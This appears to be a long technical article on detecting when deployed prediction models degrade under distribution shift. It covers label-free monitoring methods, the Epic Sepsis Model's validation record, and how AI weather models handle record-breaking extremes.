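Suppose a model uses the operating temperature of a machine part to predict whether it will fail within a year. The parts in its training data ran at 20 to 60 degrees, and the hotter ones failed more often. A factory applies the model to 1,000 parts that run at 80 to 100 degrees, and the model predicts that all of them will fail. Failures might keep increasing with heat, or a protective layer might form on the metal above 70 degrees.

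| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Same | Same |
| Temperatures of the new parts | Same | Same |
| Model's predictions and confidence | Same | Same |
| New parts that fail | 900 | 100 |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 10% |

Any calculation that uses only the first three rows gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Testing a few parts to failure would quickly show which world is the real one.

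The covariate shift assumption, that the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, is true in both worlds, but it doesn't help because the training data contain nothing above 60 degrees. Garg and colleagues therefore add the condition that the new inputs must lie where training inputs occur. If both conditions hold, a developer can use importance weighting, which means weighting each labelled training case by how much more common its input has become and then calculating the weighted error rate.

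Nobody can confirm from inputs alone that the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. Garg and colleagues show this by comparing covariate shift with label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes but each answer still comes with the same kinds of input. For example, a training set might contain 50 ill patients, 45 of whom cough, and 50 healthy ones, 15 of whom cough. A model that calls only the coughing patients ill is wrong about 15 healthy patients and 5 ill ones, an error rate of 20%. At a new clinic, 84 of 100 patients cough.

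| Assumption | What stays the same | Ill patients at the new clinic | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 75% of coughing patients are ill, and 12.5% of the others | 65 | 23% |
| Label shift | 90% of ill patients cough, and 30% of healthy ones | 90 | 12% |

The model has become either worse or much better, and the number of coughing patients is consistent with both. Diagnosing a few of these patients would help to determine which is true. Of 20 coughing patients, about 15 would be ill under covariate shift and about 19 under label shift.

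Estimates of accuracy can still work well if their assumption holds. Garg and colleagues proposed a method called average thresholded confidence, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out training cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on new data. This assumes that the share below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift. The table compares this method with using the model's average confidence as the estimate of accuracy. Each figure is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, after temperature scaling.

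| Test images | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 points | 11.4 points |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 points | 10.3 points |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 points | 18.3 points |

New kinds are subtypes of a class that are missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds in a class of dogs. The method is better than the alternative in every row, but it is least accurate where the model most needs to extrapolate.

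### How an average hides a small group

Even when labels are prompt and complete, an error can go unnoticed for years if people look only at the overall error rate. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and then its error rate rises to 40% in a group that makes up 2% of cases. The overall rate rises only to 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.7%.

A standard test for such a rise has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.057, the number of labelled cases it needs is approximately

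n = [1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 6,250.

At 100 labelled cases a month, that takes a little over five years. About 125 people from the group would pass through the system in that time, and the model would get 50 of them wrong.

Monitoring the group separately would require seven of its cases. Raising an alarm at two or more errors in seven gives a 4.4% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting the rise. The group supplies two cases a month, so collecting seven takes three and a half months.

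That assumes someone knows which group to watch. If there are 50 groups of equal size, each tested at a 5% false alarm rate, two or three will raise a false alarm on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each test needs a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Five errors in 16 cases would then be enough for an alarm, with an 83% chance of detection. Collecting 16 cases takes eight months, which is still far less than five years, but any delay in the labels adds to that time. The method also only works if the data record which group each case belongs to, and an unfamiliar group may have no category of its own.

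### Comparing the new inputs with the old

Because labels are scarce, many monitoring tools check only the inputs. They compare a window of new inputs with a reference sample from the training period and raise an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain or exceeds a fixed limit.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested such tools on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and applied them to others, on one of which the smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The tools compared embeddings in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Detection generally improved with larger windows, but it depended heavily on the statistical test. One test did well with 16 images, while another missed most of the shifted windows until they were larger. Single images could be scored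 immediately, but the scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well.

Waiting for the window to fill delays detection. A clinic that scans two patients a day needs a month to collect 64 scans. If 2% of its patients belong to an unfamiliar group, the window will contain only one or two of their scans, too few to change the overall distribution much.

Comparing inputs assumes that harmful changes show up in the inputs and that changes in the inputs are harmful. Solozobov tested both assumptions with a simple fraud model on about 590,000 online transactions made over six months. He trained the model on the first 30 days and tracked changes in its inputs, outputs and uncertainty over the next five 30-day periods. He also altered the later data in different ways and measured the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds caught with the share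 of fraud alerts that are right.

When Solozobov added noise to three input variables, the combined signal fell clearly in all five periods. In the first period, the signal for the inputs dropped from 0.95 to 0, its worst possible value, but the model's F1 score was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. An engineer who responded to that drop would have been reacting to a harmless shift. By the fifth period, with much more noise, the F1 score was 0.123, compared with 0.142 without noise.

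In another test, Solozobov kept the inputs the same and relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate. The F1 score fell to 0.008 by the last period, but the signals were necessarily identical to those without any relabelling, because neither the inputs nor the model had changed. The test shows that these signals cannot detect this kind of change, but it does not measure how often real fraud changes in this way.

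Detecting the change in all five noisy periods also depended on favourable conditions. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the combined signal fell at least 0.05 below its value for the same period without the noise. The operator of a deployed model has no noise-free copy of the period to compare with.

Other indirect evidence can make up for some of the missing answers. Solozobov lists disagreement between models, the number of complaints and overrides, approximate labels from other sources, and labels that arrive early. For example, early labels can be used to estimate a total. If banks usually learn of 30% of frauds within a week, 12 reports in the first week suggest about 40 frauds overall. This estimate will be wrong if customers start to report fraud faster or more slowly, or if new kinds of fraud take longer to discover. The experiment did not include any of these four kinds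 of evidence.

### Measuring disagreement between models

A monitor could avoid some false alarms by checking whether a shift affects the model's answers. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called D3M. If models that fit the training data equally well disagree about new cases, D3M treats the disagreement as a sign of extrapolation.

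D3M works in three steps:

1. During training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible class scores for each input instead of a single set. Random draws from this range serve as alternative models.
2. Before deployment, the developer takes many samples of familiar cases. For each sample, D3M calculates how often each alternative disagrees with the main model and stores the highest of these rates.
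3. In use, D3M makes the same calculation for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, for example, 90% of the stored rates.

Suppose the highest disagreement rate was below 12% in nine out of ten familiar samples of 50 cases. If it is 20% in a new batch of 50, D3M raises an alarm. With this setting, about one batch in ten will cause a false alarm when nothing has changed, or about five a year for a hospital that checks weekly.

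Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and microscope slides of lymph nodes from another hospital. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm. Detectron also measures disagreement, but it needs the training data and further training during use. MMD-D compares distributions.

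| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | MMD-D, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% | 27% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Lymph nodes | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% | 69% |

Disagreement was a much better signal on these data. D3M's results varied greatly between runs on the heart records, which may be why its detection rate appears to drop when the number of cases rises from 10 to 20. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisy with small batches.

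The researchers also tested a harmless shift in the data. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted which patients would die within 14 days, and its performance hardly changed over the following years. D3M raised fewer alarms on these later records than the other methods did. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the change.

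D3M's guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input is the same in training and in use, so it can miss a change in that relation. They also assume that the model family can express the true rule. The straight lines fitted to y = x² violate this second assumption, and because they make nearly the same wrong prediction at x = 3, a monitor that measures disagreement would not raise an alarm. A neural network is more flexible, but D3M's alternatives share every layer except the last, so one misleading embedding can affect them all, as in the satellite experiment.

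### Reproducing the shift on old cases with known labels

Leest and colleagues use old labels to estimate how much a new shift matters. Their method starts from the fact that the same change in the inputs can have different causes. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, and many users' recorded listening time drops to zero. These users may have lost interest and be more likely to cancel, or the software may have failed to match them with their listening records, in which case they are as likely to stay as before.

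An estimate that assumes the wrong cause of a shift can be worse than no estimate. Leest and colleagues simulated two causes, a change in the population and a fault in the data, and compared two existing methods with the assumption that the model's F1 score had not changed. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport matches new records to similar old ones and carries over their labels, which suits a fault in the data. The figures are the average errors in the estimated F1 score.

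| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Their own method reproduces both kinds of change. Engineers log what happens inside the data pipeline, such as whether each lookup succeeded and how old the stored figures are. The method then introduces the same faults into old cases with known labels, weights those cases to resemble the current population, and measures the model's performance on them. In tests with missing data, its estimates of the subscription model's accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 points for importance weighting and 13.5 points for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best across the datasets.

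This approach handles harmless shifts differently, since it can flag a change and then estimate that the change hardly matters. In a twelve-week demonstration, Leest and colleagues tested for five kinds of fault each week at a 10% significance level. Even without any faults, these 60 tests could have produced up to about six false flags on average. The size of a real fault was also a poor guide to its effect. In week 6, user profile lookups failed for a substantial share of cases, but repairing them would have gained little. A change in how the system recorded payment methods mattered more.

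The method relies on engineers having logged the relevant faults, and on old cases that resemble the new ones. It can give more weight to rare old cases but can't create labels for a kind of customer the service never had. It also assumes that people with the same values for the comparable features still behave as before. In week 8 of the demonstration, the model's performance dropped sharply and the observed share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The method missed the drop, and the labels couldn't have revealed it at the time either because they arrived 37 days late.

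### Combining a few new labels with many predictions

The remaining option is to obtain some new labels and get as much information from them as possible. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PPRM, which uses a second model to predict labels for many unlabelled cases and a few true labels to correct for that model's mistakes.

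Suppose a second model guesses the labels for 1,500 unlabelled cases, and the deployed model's answers differ from those guesses in 12% of them. On 100 cases with true labels, the deployed model is wrong 15% of the time, but comparing it with the guessed labels gives an error rate of 11%. The guesses therefore make the error look 4 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. A better second model reduces the random variation in the estimate, so the monitor can raise an alarm sooner.

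PPRM calculates a lower limit for the deployed model's average error since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit for the original error plus a tolerance that the operator chooses. The operator also sets the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the method stays within this maximum without any assumption about the kind of shift. Their default maximum was 25%. A shift counts as harmless if the average error stays within the tolerance, however much the inputs change.

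In the experiments, each time step supplied one case with a true label and 15 without. In the image test, noise gradually made the photographs harder to classify. In the language model test, harder questions began at step 200.

| Test | Error exceeds the limit | Alarm from PPRM | Alarm from true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

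A method that used no labels never raised an alarm in the image test. PPRM shortened the delay before an alarm by about 20% for the image classifier and 12% for the language model, a useful but modest improvement. With GPT-4.1, the strongest of the second models tested, the alarm for the language model came at about step 450.

Averaging over the whole monitoring period causes part of the delay. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 600 steps, then jumps to 15%, and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 points. The average since the start doesn't reach 10% until step 1,200, so the method isn't designed to raise an alarm during the first 600 steps after the jump. The average can also hide a high error rate in a small group, as in the earlier calculation.

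PPRM's guarantee needs at least one true label at every step, from cases that represent everything the model currently handles. If labels take four months to arrive, the evidence needed to raise an alarm is also delayed by four months. A lender who only has labels for approved applicants can't provide a representative sample. For the group of 100 applicants, PPRM would receive true labels only from the 20 who repaid, and these would reveal no errors by the model.

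## Observations of models in use: hospital predictions and weather forecasts

Labels are less selective in hospitals than in lending, because hospital records usually show which patients developed a disease. Anyone with access to those records and a model's past scores can check the model. Researchers published such a check of a sepsis model about three years after its release, when hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted it.

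### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

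Epic's sepsis model adds up weighted items from a patient's record and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 100. Epic trained it on records from three health care organizations, which it has not named. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at the University of Michigan's hospital, which was not one of the three. The model updated each patient's score every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

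In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They mainly measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's medical centre.

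The model also raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave Malcom two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh described the disagreement as one about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

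### Scores calculated after treatment had begun

The second reason matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the model's score at 12:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1 pm. A test that counts every score before 1 pm would credit the model with a 40-minute warning, although the doctor had suspected sepsis since noon.

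Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such cases. They studied 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

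| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model failed to flag 62% of the sepsis cases before patients met the criteria, and 80% before clinicians had started to act. At that stage an alert was right 5% of the time, about the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so the alerts were no better than picking patients at random.

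Part of this decline would occur with any model, because a shorter series of scores has fewer chances to cross the threshold and a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. The orders are also an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognized sepsis, since a doctor may order a blood culture to rule it out. But an AUC below 0.5 leaves little doubt that the first version gave clinicians at this hospital almost no useful warning.

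### Definition, patient mix and extrapolation

The dispute over which scores count could explain the whole drop from Epic's figures to 0.63, even if the model did no worse on unfamiliar patients. In the table above, the AUC for the same patients in the same hospital is 0.87 or 0.62 depending only on which scores are counted. That difference is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan researchers' result.

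A different mix of patients can also lower accuracy. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters in nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

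A model's AUC can be lower in one hospital than in another even if every predicted risk is exactly right. Suppose half the patients in one hospital have a 1% risk of sepsis and the other half a 9% risk. A model that assigns these risks correctly has an AUC of 0.71. In a second hospital, where half the patients have a 7% risk and half a 9% risk, an equally correct model has an AUC of only 0.53, because the patients' risks are closer together.

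*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version. The lowest matches the AUC that Kamran and colleagues found for scores before treatment, so the range reflects different definitions as well as different hospitals.

The errors would count as extrapolation if the model made them on kinds of patients that its training data hardly covered. That may well have happened in a university hospital with many complicated cases, but none of these studies tested it. Testing it would require knowing which patients were missing from the records of the three unnamed organizations. The case is good evidence that a widely used model can perform badly for years before a study reveals it, but little can be inferred from it about how often extrapolation is the cause.

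### Alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

In spring 2020, the model received unfamiliar inputs. Epic had released it in 2018, so its training data contained no patients with COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including at most one per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
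|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average, but the absence of the cancelled patients explains only part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. Even if none of the 3,525 patients no longer in the count would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than those before the pandemic, or whom the model scored differently.

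Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. Those alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections. The surge in alerts shows that an unfamiliar disease changed the model's output, but it doesn't establish that the model made an extrapolation error.

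The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported getting too many. The hospital's study of the model's accuracy, which used data from stays in 2018 and 2019, came out in 2021.

Nurses could see the extra alerts as they arrived, and each one required a response. Missed cases are harder to notice. If the model gives a patient with sepsis a score of 3, no alert appears, a doctor makes the diagnosis in the usual way, and nobody has a reason to look up the score. Finding the missed cases requires listing every patient who had sepsis and checking whether an alert came first.

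The difference between false alarms and missed cases is only part of the explanation. Most of the model's alerts were already false before the pandemic, and the hospital had left them switched on. The nurses reported a sudden change. If a model extrapolates badly from its first day in a new hospital, its rate of false alarms may be steady, and staff there will have no better period to compare it with.

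### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that it addressed the earlier methodological problems and that each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. They tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The table gives the range across the four systems. To measure the share of alerts that were correct, they set each system's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

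| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Alerts that were right | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better in every system. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The first version had done worst in this comparison.

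Hospitals still need to check the model locally. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or raise far more alerts than it expected. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

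The study could not count sepsis cases that both the model and the staff missed. Its definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so those patients appear in the data as not having sepsis.

By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures that Epic gave the researchers. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. The problem was public knowledge by then, so these organizations' delay was no longer due to the problem going undetected.

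### Four clinical systems over two years

Most studies of the Epic model compare hospitals or definitions. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) instead follows four clinical systems in one large health care organization for 18 to 24 months after they entered use. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time.

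Kopanitsa compared each system's results before use with those from its first six months of use and from later months. Kopanitsa used both the AUC and the calibration slope, which compares the spread of predicted risks with the spread of actual risks. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme relative to the average, with high risks predicted too high and low risks too low.

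| System | AUC before use | AUC, first six months | AUC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

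In systems A and B, the AUC barely changed in the first six months while calibration got worse. System A also began to overestimate risk overall, with a calibration intercept of −0.36. If the slope and intercept describe the same line, a predicted risk of 80% in the later period corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have learned of the problem late. In system D, the loss of ranking accuracy was more serious.

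*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes another study that found the same order of events. Over nine years, seven models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual ones.

Kopanitsa also looked for early warning signs that don't depend on labels. The share of missing inputs and the delay before data arrived rose before or while calibration worsened. In systems A and B, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. The association between missing inputs and a worsening slope ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems, where 0 means no association. For changes in patient demographics, it was no stronger than −0.06.

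This pattern fits a shift in the inputs, since a model that learned from complete records has to score more and more incomplete ones. But it doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline. Two quantities that change steadily over two years will be correlated even if neither affects the other, and Kopanitsa presents the results as associations. The early warning may also have given the hospital little extra time in systems A and B, where labels typically arrived within two weeks, so a monthly calibration check could have found the drift within the first months. The early warning would have helped more in system C, where a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks.

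All four systems belong to one organization and are anonymous, so nobody outside can repeat the analysis or find out which products were involved. Kopanitsa calls the study a conceptual and methodological contribution and warns against treating its rates of decline as universal. The study also left out any system that its operators had retrained or whose threshold they had changed, which removes many of the cases where somebody noticed a problem and fixed it.

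### Which hospital models get studied

Researchers could study the Epic model because the Michigan hospital had stored its scores, and they had a strong reason to because hundreds of other hospitals used it. A model that one hospital built for itself might make the same errors without anyone publishing them. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

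It is hard to say which way this selection distorts the evidence. Suppose hospitals use 100 models, 20 of which have serious errors, and researchers study the 10 that staff have complained about most. If they find serious errors in eight, the published failure rate is 80%, four times the true rate, and the other 12 faulty models remain in use undetected. If researchers instead study models in hospitals with unusually careful supervision, the published rate will be too low. Studying more of the models that already attract attention would not correct either distortion.

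### Weather forecasts get their labels within days

Most of these difficulties do not arise with weather forecasts. Researchers can compare a forecast for Thursday with Thursday's weather, whether or not the forecast was alarming, and issuing it does not change the weather. Large public archives hold past forecasts from many models, so researchers can test the models on every day of a year without the permission they would need from a hospital.

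Conventional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The best known are those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI weather models learn from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old measurements with a physics-based model. They are much faster than conventional models and now often have smaller average errors. Extrapolation is a practical concern for them because climate change produces temperatures that did not occur in the training years.

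### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this situation deliberately in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015 after removing every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and a quarter of the data in total. For comparison, they trained other copies on all the data and on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept.

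They then tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Copies trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. Copies trained without them barely forecast pressures below 980. When the forecast started after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988, these copies predicted that the storm would weaken.

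One example is Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the two comparison versions reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. Every forecast from the copies trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hectopascals, the pressure of a moderate Category 3 storm, for all five days, and nothing in the output indicated that these forecasts were wrong.

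The usual tests would not have revealed the problem either, because all the versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker tropical storms and the paths of strong ones. A check on the range of pressures would also have missed it, because the remaining data contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals in storms outside the tropics. Those storms have a different relation between pressure and wind, and they did not help the model forecast tropical ones.

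Training on strong storms from another ocean helped. When the researchers removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model could still forecast them there to some extent. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Forecasting an event that is new to a region can therefore require little extrapolation if the model has learned from similar events elsewhere.

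This study is the clearest evidence of extrapolation error in an AI weather model, because the researchers knew exactly what the training data lacked. It covers only one type of extreme and one model, FourCastNet, which is older than the models in the newest comparisons. Sun and colleagues expect similar results for other models because those models learn in a similar way.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

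To study extremes that nobody removed from the training data on purpose, researchers compare forecasts with historical records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) divided the world's land outside Antarctica into about 244,000 grid cells. It found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, each beyond anything in the same cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017.

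They tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Over the whole year, the AI models were better at forecasting wind, and all but Pangu-Weather were better at temperature for most forecast lengths. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every length, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

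Heat records made up about 0.09% of the land temperatures in the 2020 test, so even large errors on them hardly affect a model's average score.

The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhongwei Zhang told the University of Geneva, in *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, that the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" near the most extreme values in their training data. The models also tended to miss the same records, so a forecaster who took agreement between them as a sign of reliability would have been wrong about many of these events.

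### An alternative explanation

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that much of this shortfall comes from the comparison. Developers train such AI models to minimize squared error, which favors forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the weather maps for a day imply an 80% chance of 38 °C and a 20% chance of 42 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 38.8 °C. If the old record is 40 °C, a model making this forecast will never predict a new record in this situation, and it will be 3.2 degrees too low on the days that reach 42 °C. This can happen even when the model's estimate of the odds is exactly right and there is no extrapolation error.

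HRES is a single simulation, so it can produce either outcome. Wessel and colleagues report that on record days HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based simulations, in more than 80% of cases. They say this is because a single simulation does not shrink towards an average. That cannot be the full explanation, because a simulation picked at random from the ensemble would be above the ensemble's average only about half the time. HRES must also have had better information about these days or tended to forecast higher temperatures.

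Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. Selecting cases where a record occurred can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so they also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES was again better. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for some of the same models. It measured statistically how much information each model's single forecasts contain about extremes. GraphCast and Fuxi scored higher than HRES in most settings, and the ranking stayed largely the same at record-breaking thresholds.

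### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the problem of averages by producing an ensemble of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. One of their measures was the share of heat records that were hotter than any simulation in the ensemble had predicted.

| Ensemble | Records above every member, ECMWF analysis | Records above every member, weather stations |
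|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 50–52% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 50–52% |

On July 19, 2022, London's temperature exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble from 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to values near the observed temperature. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble on the accuracy of the predicted chance of a heat record, and WeatherGen scored 21% better.

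The AI models' probabilities were also well calibrated. Records occurred 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as these models predicted, compared with 1.48 times for the physics-based ensemble. A standard statistical correction, which many weather services apply, reduced the physics-based ensemble's missed records to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

These results give strong reason to doubt that AI models in general cannot predict temperatures above the hottest in their training data, but they don't show that the models extrapolate well. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, and the storm experiment suggests that models can apply patterns learned from one place to another. The developers had also tuned both models on more recent ECMWF data, so some records relative to 1979–2017 may not have been new to them. Wessel and colleagues say their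 results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they studied only one year and one variable.

Which events count as records depends on the dataset used as the truth. The main test used ECMWF's own analysis of the weather at each moment. This analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. When tested against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble predicted records better for some forecast lengths. The AI models again did better when tested against station measurements, which neither was trained on directly, but their lead was smaller than in the main test. Half of the station records were still hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted.

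### Storm paths and peak winds

The results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested the same two AI models, which they call FGN and GenCast, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78%. FGN was also better at locating the areas with the strongest winds.

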